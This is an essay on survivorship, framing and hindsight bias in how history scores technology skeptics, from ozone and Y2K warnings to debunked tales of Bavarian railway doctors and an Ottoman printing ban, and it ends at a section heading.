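# Survivorship and framing bias in how history judges technology skeptics

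## What does it mean to say that technology skeptics were wrong?

A technology skeptic is anyone who doubts that a technology will work, warns that it will do harm, or objects to who gains and who loses by it. A warning here is a public claim that a technology will cause a stated harm, usually unless someone acts. Plato, in the *Phaedrus*, recorded the complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and nineteenth-century doctors told women that novels and bicycles would injure them. Many present-day writers conclude from these episodes that skeptics have a poor record, and they use that record as evidence in current disputes, above all the one over artificial intelligence, where some of the people issuing warnings also build the systems.

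### The argument from past mistakes

In the strongest version of the argument, nearly every important technology drew predictions of serious harm when it was new. The harm never came, or was much smaller than predicted, because people adapted in ways the critics could not foresee. Today's critics reason much as the earlier ones did, and they too insist that their own case is the exception. Listeners should therefore presume that a new warning is mistaken until the critic produces specific evidence. A few counterexamples would not refute this version, since it concerns only the presumption a listener should start with.

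The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, by which he meant a contagious belief that the technology will destroy the world or society. He was firmest about technological unemployment, in which machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Each wave of that fear comes with the claim that this time is different, he wrote, "and yet, it never happens." As evidence, he cited the alarms over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and wrote that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He conceded that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern.

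In his lecture *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Nathan Myhrvold (2018), formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the fear that innovation will throw millions out of work and society into crisis "has never once proved correct." He argued that clever people keep making this mistake because nobody can foresee how an economy will adapt, and they assume that it won't.

The journalist Jason Feifer was more careful. He and Louis Anslow had spent years reading old attacks on new inventions for a history podcast, and Feifer (2018) reported in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted." He allowed, however, that current fears might prove justified. The podcast shares its name with a website, Pessimists Archive, which collects clippings of old alarms in the belief that the best cure for fear of new things is seeing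 what earlier generations feared. Its supporters back it to encourage and defend technological progress. Andreessen cited the collection in his essay, and Pessimists Archive lists him among its endorsers, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, described a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of a technology starts low, rises as activists and journalists spread it, falls as the public gets used to the product, and ends in ridicule. They traced the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film, placed generative AI in the rising stage, and asked lawmakers to pause rules aimed directly at it. The cycle does not account for warnings that turn out to be sound. Sound and unsound warnings would look the same during the rising stage, so a lawmaker who knows only that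 fear is rising cannot use the cycle to tell them apart.

The argument circulated widely in late 2026. On 1 October, Queen (2026) published *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All*, whose headline continues "Just Like Everything Else Was Supposed To". Six weeks later, Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, told readers of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that history is "a helpful guide". Marie Boran's September column for an Irish technology site, *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), made the argument with more reservations. Boran called worry about jobs reasonable, and she thought it was new and worth watching that the loudest alarms now come from AI's own makers. She still predicted that in thirty years someone would write a column about the great AI panic of the 2020s.

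### Four kinds of skeptic

All of these writers speak of critics or alarmists as one group, but the people they describe made at least four kinds of claim. A mistake about one kind may not be evidence about the others.

Collections of mocked predictions consist largely of claims that a technology would not work or that nobody would want it. *A brief history of tech skepticism*, published in strategy+business, lists fourteen quotations dated from 1825 to 2006 and introduces them as examples of innovations that experts dismissed as "pointless, dangerous, funny, or all three". None of the quotations includes a claim that anything is dangerous. The *Literary Digest* is quoted as predicting that the automobile would never become as common as the bicycle, and the film executive Darryl Zanuck as predicting that people would tire of television. If the quotations are genuine, these speakers underestimated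 a technology. Their mistakes are poor evidence against someone who fears that a technology will be too powerful, and might even count slightly in that person's favor.

Other skeptics say that a technology will do harm. One doctor in Feifer's collection described a patient in 1852 as incurably insane from reading novels, and another warned in 1896 that cycling could displace the uterus. These are claims about cause and effect, which medical evidence can settle.

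Another complaint is about who gains and who loses from a technology. Feifer treats it as protectionism, citing horse-cab drivers, who did their best business in the rain and sneered at the umbrella, and the dairy industry, which vilified margarine. The development scholar Calestous Juma was more sympathetic. According to UnHerd, his book *Innovation and Its Enemies* sets out the rational grounds people had for resisting margarine, tractors and recorded music. People whose livelihoods are at stake may well exaggerate the danger to everyone else and still be right about the danger to themselves, even if the technology later succeeds. American musicians, for example, stopped making records in 1942. They failed to prevent recordings from spreading, but Grady and Castro report that their union secured royalties in return for winding down the ban.

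Finally, some people object to losing a way of life. The writer Nicholas Carr, quoted in the Tow Center's *Technology Criticism and Notions of Progress*, holds that people who choose a technology are also choosing how they will work and live. Someone who objects on this ground may predict the future perfectly and still dislike it. Two writers have judged much the same fear about the car in opposite ways. Feifer's examples of misplaced alarm include a Princeton dean in the 1920s who complained that the car let young people go off unchaperoned on Sundays instead of to church. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism*, a 2019 reply to the podcast, argues that moralists were right to expect the car to encourage dating and casual sex, but wrong to think a good society could not survive it. The two hardly disagree about what happened, only about whether it was bad, which the historical record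 cannot settle.

One critic can belong to several of these groups. The composer John Philip Sousa attacked the phonograph in 1906. He predicted that the next generation would become "human phonographs", lamented the decline of singing at home, and protested that companies were copying composers' work by the thousand. Feifer calls Sousa's fears laughably wrong. Grady and Castro agree about most of them but treat composers' rights as a legitimate issue.

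### What to fix before scoring a claim

Andreessen asks of people who fear AI, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" These are fair questions, and they apply equally to anyone who claims that past skeptics were wrong. Someone judging that claim has to settle five things.

- *Which harm?* "It will ruin music" could mean fewer paid musicians, fewer amateur singers or worse songs. Each needs different evidence.
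- *How large?* Myhrvold's "never once" depends on a high threshold. He counts a fear as correct only if technology was the primary cause of significant unemployment or widespread hardship. The collapse of a single trade in a single county would not qualify.
- *To whom?* To show that computers did no damage on Wall Street, Myhrvold notes that daily trading in New York rose from about 29 million shares in 1978 to over a billion. That measures the health of the industry. It leaves open what became of the clerks who used to carry the paper slips.
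- *By when?* A harm may take decades to appear, and a prediction without a date can never fail.
- *On what assumption about preventive action?* Most warnings carry an "unless". Quillette gives the example of Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer until governments banned it by treaty. Somebody who looked only at the damage that never came could mistake an acted-on warning, one that led people to prevent the harm, for a false alarm, where later evidence shows that the harm was not there. A missed warning is one that was sound but that nobody acted on in time.

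Claims about probability are harder to judge. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) discusses the claim that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity by 2030, and advises asking who gains from such a number and what data lie behind it. Suppose 2030 passes safely. A forecaster who said 10 percent gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, and one who saw no danger gave it 100 percent, so survival would favor the second forecaster only by a ratio of ten to nine. Judging such forecasters properly requires checking, across many forecasts, whether about a tenth of the things they rated at 10 percent happened.

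An invented case shows how much the five choices matter. A doctor in a small town warns that a cheap new indoor heater "will kill dozens of people here". Nobody dies from it in the first year. Its fumes kill three people in the second year and three in the third, all tenants of basement flats. The council then makes vents compulsory, and the heater kills no one for the rest of the decade. Over the ten years, the heater also prevents 30 deaths from cold by keeping more homes warm, but none of the people it saves are basement tenants.

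| How the scorer reads the warning | Result | Verdict on the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of deaths within ten years | 6 deaths | Wrong |
| Dozens of deaths within ten years if the council does nothing | 27 deaths, at three a year from the second year on | Right |
| Some deaths within ten years | 6 deaths | Right |
| Some deaths within one year | No deaths | Wrong |
| More deaths than before in the town as a whole | 24 fewer deaths | Wrong |
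| More deaths than before among basement tenants | 6 more deaths | Right |

The heater is the same in every row. The doctor's words, "dozens" and "will", favor the first reading, but the doctor went to the council to demand vents and so clearly had the second in mind. The second reading also depends on the 27 deaths, which are an estimate of what would have happened. A scorer who doubts that the early pace would have continued can reject that estimate.

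### Base rates and the errors that distort them

A *base rate* is the share of cases in a defined group that turned out a certain way. If 70 percent of small businesses fail, the figure Quillette gives, then 70 percent is a sensible first guess at the chance that a cousin's new shop will fail, before anyone looks at the shop itself. For warnings, the base rate is the share that proved true. The argument from past mistakes amounts to a claim that this share is close to zero. Feifer supports that claim with many vivid cases, but not with a count of how many warnings proved true and how many did not.

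A *reference class* is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new one, and it supplies the base rate. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver will find different accident rates among all drivers, teenagers, and teenagers in rural areas. The driver may belong to all three groups, so the premium depends on which one the insurer picks. Quillette argues against the optimists by picking the class of all new products. Companies launch 30,000 consumer products a year and 95 percent of them fail, so in that class the doubter is nearly always right. But these are commercial failures. They support skeptics who say that a product will not catch on, but they are not evidence that a product will do harm. Quillette's defense of skepticism in general therefore fails to separate two kinds of skeptic, much as the lists of mocked predictions do.

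*Framing bias* is error that comes from how people retell a past claim, such as by dropping its context or judging it by a standard its author did not hold. For example, a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, the day stays dry, and a neighbor complains that the forecaster "said it would rain". Critics of technology have long complained of similar treatment. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in a 1986 passage that the Tow Center reprints, wrote that anyone who examined technology's part in social problems was "tarred with the same idiot brush" and labeled antitechnology, whatever they had criticized.

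*Survivorship bias* is error that comes from studying only the cases that passed some filter. People who admire a grandmother's fifty-year-old refrigerator often decide that manufacturers used to build things better, forgetting the refrigerators of the same age that were thrown out decades ago. Feifer writes that he and Anslow read the doomsaying about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". That selection excludes products that governments banned or that buyers gave up as too dangerous, so critics of those products had little chance of entering the sample. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs raised the point in his annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, beside the sentence praising the Pessimists Archive. He asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, "Where are those people in the Pessimists Archive?"

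## How does the record come to remember some skeptics and forget others?

Many of the vindicated critics whom Alan Jacobs asked about opposed technologies that have since disappeared, and the critics were forgotten along with them. Others gave warnings that looked unnecessary once the problems had been fixed in response, or won so completely that people no longer think of them as skeptics. But people also forget many critics who were wrong, so selective memory can make skeptics look better or worse than they were.

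### Critics of technologies that disappeared

"Most inventions are never used; many innovations fail," the historian David Edgerton (2008) wrote in *The Shock of the Old*, and he asked historians to make room for the failures. In the chapter "Invention," he complained that readers have no history of invention, only histories of some inventions that later succeeded. Patents give a rough idea of how much is missing. Owners have kept at most a tenth of them in force for the full term, and most turn out to have no value.

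Specialists have neglected failure too. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker cited someone else's claim that 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture* contained only nine articles on failed innovations. That count is more than forty years old, but *The Elephant in the Room*, a business-history paper on the normality of failure, makes the same complaint.

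This neglect hurts skeptics who say that a machine will not work. In the nineteenth century, promoters proposed sending passengers the 600 km from London to Edinburgh through tubes in minutes. Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno optimism* notes that not everyone embraced the idea. The doubters were right, but hardly anyone could name one of them today, while Darryl Zanuck, who wrongly doubted television, still appears in a magazine's list of foolish predictions.

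Skeptics who warn of harm are in a different position, because their warning is never tested if nobody builds the technology. In the 1960s the United States planned a fleet of supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere. Halstead Harrison and Harold Johnston warned in 1970 and 1971 that nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The country never built the fleet, and only the Concorde and a Soviet rival flew, in small numbers. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the ozone warnings and a 1975 federal study with getting the American plans shelved. But the study came too late to have done that, because Congress had already cut off money for the American plane in 1971, after a debate in which cost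 and noise were major concerns.

Whatever stopped the plane, a full fleet never flew, so nobody will ever measure what it would have done to the ozone layer. Johnston therefore fits neither a list of people who attacked inventions now taken for granted nor a list of skeptics who were proved right.

Critics of banned products are somewhat easier to find in the record. Edgerton names asbestos and CFC gases among the few things going out of use as the world economy grows. After the bans, doctors kept studying the damage from asbestos and atmospheric scientists kept studying the damage from CFCs, so readers can still find in the resulting literature the people who objected.

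### Warnings that people acted on

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They were safe to handle because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, explained in *Nature* why this stability was also a danger. Their paper, *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, said that the gases survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and is then released to destroy more.

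The two chemists then held a press conference, where they said that even a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States and called for a ban on spray cans that used CFCs. Several companies, starting with SC Johnson, began to advertise ozone-safe sprays, and most of the American industry had stopped using CFCs in sprays by the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Nobody had yet measured any ozone depletion. According to *International Agreements on CFC Usage*, a university teaching page, the governments that banned the sprays in the 1970s relied on the chemists' prediction.

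The measurements came later, in May 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply every spring since at least 1981. In September 1987, 24 nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs and related gases, and governments repeatedly tightened it. Andersen and colleagues report that countries had phased out 99 percent of the controlled substances by 2017, and they expect chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of the century.

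The chemists were right about the cause, but they and their allies had not foreseen the Antarctic hole, and the scientists most involved in ozone policy were not watching the Antarctic stations closely. A strict judge might count that against them, but few would call the warning a false alarm.

Some people call the ozone hole a false alarm. In July 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh reminded his followers of the years of panic over it and remarked that everyone had then "suddenly just stopped talking about it", as Bossinakis (2022) reported in *Skeptic Gets Demolished*. A year later Haag (2023), in *No, the hole in the ozone layer has not repaired itself*, checked posts that called the hole a hoax and a manufactured emergency. Another viral post compared the hole with its size in 1989 and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had not worked, a claim that Climate Fact Checks' *Scientists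 Dismiss Viral Claim That the Ozone Hole Is "Unchanged" Since 1989* rated false. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the chemistry predicts a slow recovery. A few posts can't establish what most people believe, but they show how people can turn a problem that is being solved into evidence against whoever raised it.

Such posts about ozone can at least be answered, because scientists measured the damage before the treaty took effect. When people act earlier, there may be no damage to point to. The best-known dispute of this kind is over the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate ages or interest payments, or stop running. Engineers warned of the problem, and in the late 1990s governments and companies spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding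 and rewriting the faulty code. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered failures but no catastrophe.

Both sides of the Y2K dispute accept that the fault was real and that programmers repaired much of it. They disagree about how much damage it would have done without those repairs, and so about how much of the money was well spent. Doubters point to countries and small businesses that did little to prepare and fared about as well as the big spenders. They conclude that most organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders reply that those countries and businesses depended less on old custom-written software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had already made for other customers.

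The comparison between countries doesn't settle the matter, because they differed in more than what they spent. It is still evidence against the wildest predictions, that power grids and food supplies would collapse, because nothing close to that happened even in badly prepared places. The engineers' narrower warning, that programs would go wrong unless someone repaired them, was sound. People casually use "Y2K" to refer to both claims, so someone who remembers only that nothing happened is likely to group the engineers with the doomsayers.

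### Critics who win and critics who lose

*The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute by the environmental campaign group EIA, reports that opponents attacked the ozone chemists as scaremongers and that a senior official at the chemical company DuPont called the ozone science "pure science fiction". The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested they were agents of the KGB. They later shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had warned about nitrogen oxides.

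Anyone describing Rowland today would probably call him an atmospheric chemist or a Nobel laureate. But he was also a technology skeptic, since he warned publicly that a successful product would do widespread harm and wanted it banned. Similarly, Frances Oldham Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962, and people remember her as a model regulator.

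If people stop calling critics skeptics once events prove them right, then "skeptics are always wrong" is true only by definition. It is hard to say how often this happens, and two famous cases are not enough to settle it. But if CFCs had proved harmless, Rowland would probably appear in collections of technology panics and be remembered as the professor who thought hairspray would cause cancer.

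In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson objected to histories that ransack the industrial revolution for forerunners of the welfare state or of modern trade unions. He wrote that such histories remember only people whose hopes anticipated what came later, while "the blind alleys, the lost causes, and the losers themselves are forgotten." He wanted to rescue hand-loom weavers, Luddites and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity."

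Thompson blamed the historians' choices, but the surviving documents are also uneven. An inventor leaves patents, and a successful firm may leave an archive and pay someone to write its history. A worker who could barely write and belonged to no lasting organization left far less, and one who broke machines at night had good reason to leave no record. Much of what survives about such people comes from magistrates, employers and newspapers, who were often hostile to them. Historians long overlooked even the hand spinners, a large workforce made up mostly of women working at home.

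The losers may still have been wrong. Thompson allowed that their hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy. He asked only that historians not judge whether people acted sensibly solely by what happened later, because "we are not at the end of social evolution ourselves." He added that causes lost in England might yet be won in Asia or Africa. Thin archives hide mistaken losers as readily as perceptive ones, so they limit what we can know about past critics without clearly making them look better or worse.

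### Why outcomes look obvious afterwards

Even with a complete archive, readers would be handicapped by knowing the outcome. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003) describes his 1975 experiments testing for this bias.

Fischhoff had students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listing advantages on both sides but leaving out the result. He randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group was not told the result. Each of the other four read an extra sentence presenting a different one of four possible results as true, so three of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each result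 had been, given the facts in the passage. In one run of the experiment, with about 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Result of the war | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this result occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true result) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
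| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons between students who heard that a result had happened and students who heard nothing. In all 24, the students who heard the result rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Which facts the students thought mattered also depended on who they believed had won. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who didn't know the result.

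In a second experiment, 80 students learned a result but had to answer as if they did not know it. They could not ignore it, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. A third experiment asked 94 students to guess how other students, who had not been told the result, had answered. Those who knew a result overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points on average. This task is close to what a modern reader does with an old warning. The reader knows that cycling did women no harm, and may feel that the doctor who warned in 1896 about displaced wombs should have known it too. When a disaster does come, the same habit makes the warning seem obvious and the officials who ignored it seem foolish.

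FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work and records two as failures. The successful one, from 2021, repeated his second experiment with 890 participants, and one of the failures dates from 2025. Fischhoff's groups were small, so his exact percentages are not very reliable. He also asked about wars, riots and psychiatric patients, not about people who had made predictions, so applying his results to technology skeptics is an inference, though a natural one.

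Historians had noticed the same habit in their own profession. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticized colleagues who sorted historical figures into friends and enemies of progress and presented the past as a steady advance toward the present. The name comes from the Whigs, the English party whose victories such histories celebrated. Butterfield wanted historians to study both sides on their own terms and to see the modern world as a result of their conflict that neither side had intended.

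Pinch and Bijker found that many histories of plastics start with the fine qualities of Bakelite, an early synthetic resin whose process its inventor published in 1909, as though its success followed from them. But hardly anyone recognized its promise for about ten years, and its market prospects worsened during the First World War. In 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete. Someone who doubted its future in 1917 had judged the market reasonably and could not have foreseen the phenol surplus.

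The sociologist David Bloor proposed a stricter rule. As Pinch and Bijker summarize it, anyone investigating why people believed something should use the same kinds of explanation whether or not the belief was true. Physicists at the turn of the twentieth century believed in X-rays, which exist, and some of them also believed in N-rays, which do not. Under Bloor's rule, a historian cannot credit the first belief to good evidence and the second to wishful thinking. Nor can a historian of skeptics explain Rowland's warning by his chemistry and the bicycle doctor's by his prejudice. The historian has to ask the same questions about both men, such as what evidence they had and what they stood to gain.

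That is a good rule for describing past critics, but it doesn't provide a way to score their warnings. Pinch and Bijker hold that truth and falsity are irrelevant to the sociologist's work, but anyone measuring how often warnings were right has to decide which ones were. A careful scorer could follow Bloor's rule when choosing and describing the cases, and set it aside only when judging whether each warning was right.

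### Forgotten cranks and celebrated Cassandras

Selective memory also helps the reputation of skeptics, because most of their mistaken warnings are forgotten. In the late 1990s the American writer Gary North told his readers that the year-2000 bug would bring down modern civilization. He had a large following, but few people outside it would recognize his name now, and less prominent alarmists are even more obscure.

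Some authors look only for the warners who were right. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy noticed that investigations after a disaster often find an expert who predicted it and was ignored. They called such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. In *Warnings*, they worked back from Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and other disasters to people who had predicted them. One was Ivor van Heerden, who modeled storm surges at Louisiana State University and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm as powerful as the one that struck in 2005.

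*Warnings* uses these cases to develop a "Cassandra coefficient", meant to show which of today's warnings deserve a closer look. According to Garber's 2017 review of the book, the coefficient has 24 factors, including whether the predicted event has ever happened before and whether the person predicting it has an off-putting personality. An analyst weighs the factors by judgment, not by a formula. The book then applies the coefficient to seven current dangers, including pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence.

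Working backward from disasters leaves out the skeptics whose warnings were wrong. Suppose a thousand analysts each pick a bank at random and warn that it is about to fail, and one bank in a hundred fails that year. About ten of the analysts will be right. An interviewer who visits only the failed banks will find about ten correct warnings that were ignored and no false alarms. A reader named Ralph Gonzalez made much the same objection in a comment on *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's summary of the book in The Penn Gazette. Gonzalez wrote that he could set up a blog for every major city on the planet and predict a severe downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities and would still deserve to be ignored.

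Van Heerden had reasons for his warning, as did most of the experts in the book. But nobody can tell which traits distinguish a sound warning without also studying equally qualified people whose warnings proved wrong, such as engineers who feared for levees that held. A professional investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor made this point in *Book review* (2018). He wrote that thousands of competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company, and that he ignores most of them because their good warnings look so much like their bad ones. He also tried the coefficient on Madoff, one of the book's own cases, and found that it would have led him to give the warnings fairly low priority. That is only one reader's scoring, but a test built from known cases should at least work on those cases.

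Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that cranks make most predictions of doom, that people rightly ignore these predictions, and that some warnings prove false after people have heeded them. They leave readers to judge the current warnings. According to Bayesian Investor, their book gives a little space to failed warnings and counts Y2K as one of them. If the defenders of the Y2K repair effort are right, then even Clarke and Eddy, who set out to honor good warnings, have misclassified one that people acted on.

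Their cases establish that officials sometimes ignore sound advice, with terrible consequences, but neither those cases nor Feifer's collection of old panics can show what share of warnings are sound.

### How much difference could selective memory make?

A little algebra shows how far these filters could distort the record. Let *p* be the true share of warnings that were correct. Let *a* be the chance that people still remember a correct warning, and *b* the chance that they still remember an incorrect one. Then

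remembered accuracy = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator is the share of all warnings that are both correct and remembered, and the denominator is the share that are remembered. The value of *p* is 0.58, the share that the sociologist Allan Mazur found in a count of old warnings. The values of *a* and *b* in the table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| True share correct (p) | Chance of remembering a correct warning (a) | Chance of remembering an incorrect one (b) | Remembered out of every 100 warnings | Remembered accuracy |
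|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.8 correct, 21 incorrect | about 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17.4 correct, 12.6 incorrect | 58% |
| 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 29 correct, 4.2 incorrect | about 87% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 correct, 9.5 incorrect | about 21% |

Forgetting doesn't bias the record if people forget correct and mistaken warnings at the same rate. In the second row, people have forgotten 70 percent of all warnings, and the share of correct warnings among the rest is still 58 percent. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, because the odds that a remembered warning was correct equal the odds for all warnings multiplied by *a*/*b*. This gives a rough test for suspected bias. Suppose only 10 percent of remembered warnings were correct, but someone argues that the true figure is 58 percent and that selective memory explains the gap. That person has to believe that people are about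 twelve times as likely to remember a mistaken warning as a correct one. This may be true, since mistaken warnings are funnier, but it needs evidence.

The formula accounts for forgotten warnings but not for misjudged ones. Some people remember the warnings about ozone and Y2K but count them as mistakes. Let *m* be the share of remembered correct warnings that people misjudge. The numerator then becomes p·a·(1 − m), and the denominator stays the same. If *p* is 0.58, correct and incorrect warnings are equally likely to be remembered, and people misjudge half of the correct ones they remember, the apparent accuracy falls to 29 percent.

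The table's first and last rows produce almost the same record, with about one remembered warning in five correct, even though most warnings were sound in the first row and nineteen in twenty were mistaken in the last. This happens because people were more likely to remember the mistaken warnings in the first case and the correct ones in the second. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to go back to sources from the time and list the warnings by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

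## Are the famous stories of foolish skeptics accurate?

Only some of the famous stories are accurate. Of seven that writers often tell against skeptics, two depend on documents nobody has found, and a third depends on a garbled sales report. The other four come from real texts, but people who retell them tend to leave out the parts that make the skeptic look more sensible.

### Stories without a document

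According to the first story, Bavaria's royal medical college warned around 1835 that rapid travel by steam would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*, and that bystanders could develop it from seeing a speeding engine. The doctors wanted a ban or, failing that, a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track. The technology site Gizmodo reported this as fact.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the report's citations in *Expertise Lost* (1994). He writes that the first historian to use it was Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian who was making fun of southern Germans. Later historians cited Treitschke or each other, and Hitler used the story in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts. Franz Feldhaus questioned the report in 1920. Researchers then searched the Bavarian archives for it without success, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that it had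 never existed.

The closest anyone has come to finding a source for the story is a volume celebrating the anniversary of the Bavarian railway. It mentions a barber and "second class healer" who raged that steam and speed would cause illness, and that even people watching a train go by could get vertigo. Joerges wrote much of his article as satire, but the citations he traces are real. If the story began with the barber, later writers turned one eccentric into a board of state physicians and presented his view as the medical opinion of the time.

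Doctors did worry about trains, and not always foolishly. They blamed railways for colds caught in tunnels and for miscarriages, but they also noticed that constant noise was dulling the hearing of railway staff. Trains also killed people, including the British politician William Huskisson, who was run over at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. In 1842, a crash and fire near Versailles killed at least fifty passengers, many of them trapped behind locked carriage doors.

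The second missing document is a decree in which the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II is said to have banned printing on pain of death. His son Selim I reportedly renewed the ban in 1515. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* dates the decree to 1484, while other versions of the story give 1483 or 1485.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Kathryn Schwartz (2017) looked for evidence that the sultans had banned printing and found only a rumor. According to a tribute by her former teacher, the historian Ann Blair (2023), the earliest claim Schwartz could find was in a French book of 1584, about a century after the supposed decree. Its author, the priest André Thevet, gave no evidence. He had traveled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and another man once sued him for plagiarism.

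Schwartz found two genuine decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to print dictionaries and works on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy, but not religion. The empire's chief religious jurist approved, provided that educated people checked the proofs.

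Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, argues that there was nevertheless "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever the legal form, because nobody could print for Muslims before 1727. He later updated the blog post with Schwartz's findings. An account by the sixteenth-century French traveler Nicolas de Nicolay gives him some support. Nicolay reported that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal had set up presses in Turkey and printed in several languages, but were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. The delay was certainly real, and Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, put it at almost three centuries.

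But there are other explanations for the delay. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any ban existed. He wrote that the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of their copyists, whose number in Constantinople he put at an improbable 90,000. The Habsburg ambassador Busbecq had reported a religious objection in 1560, that scriptures would no longer be scriptures once printed, but he also said that no nation was readier to adopt useful foreign inventions. And the permit of 1727 changed little. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, which suggests that a decree was not the main obstacle.

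The head of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." Some people attribute the line to Thomas Watson Sr. and others to his son. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, found no record of it before 1981, when it appeared in a book of misguided predictions. In *Our Daily Bleg*, he quotes IBM's explanation that people misunderstood something the younger Watson told stockholders in 1953. IBM had shown the plans for a single model, the 701, to about 20 likely customers. It expected five orders and got 18. Watson was describing surprisingly strong demand, but people retold his remark as a prediction of almost none.

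In 1998, a contributor to an academic mailing list had already complained that nobody who repeated the line gave a source and that everyone seemed content to laugh at it (Humanist, *old IBM statement*, 1998).

Douglas Hartree, Britain's leading expert on calculating machines, did make nearly the same mistake, though. Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950, recalled in a 1969 lecture that he had asked Hartree for advice. Hartree told him that three computers then being built, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) reproduces the passage. Bowden was remembering a conversation almost twenty years old, but he added that Hartree kept telling the story of his own mistake for the rest of his life.

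### Stories with a real text behind them

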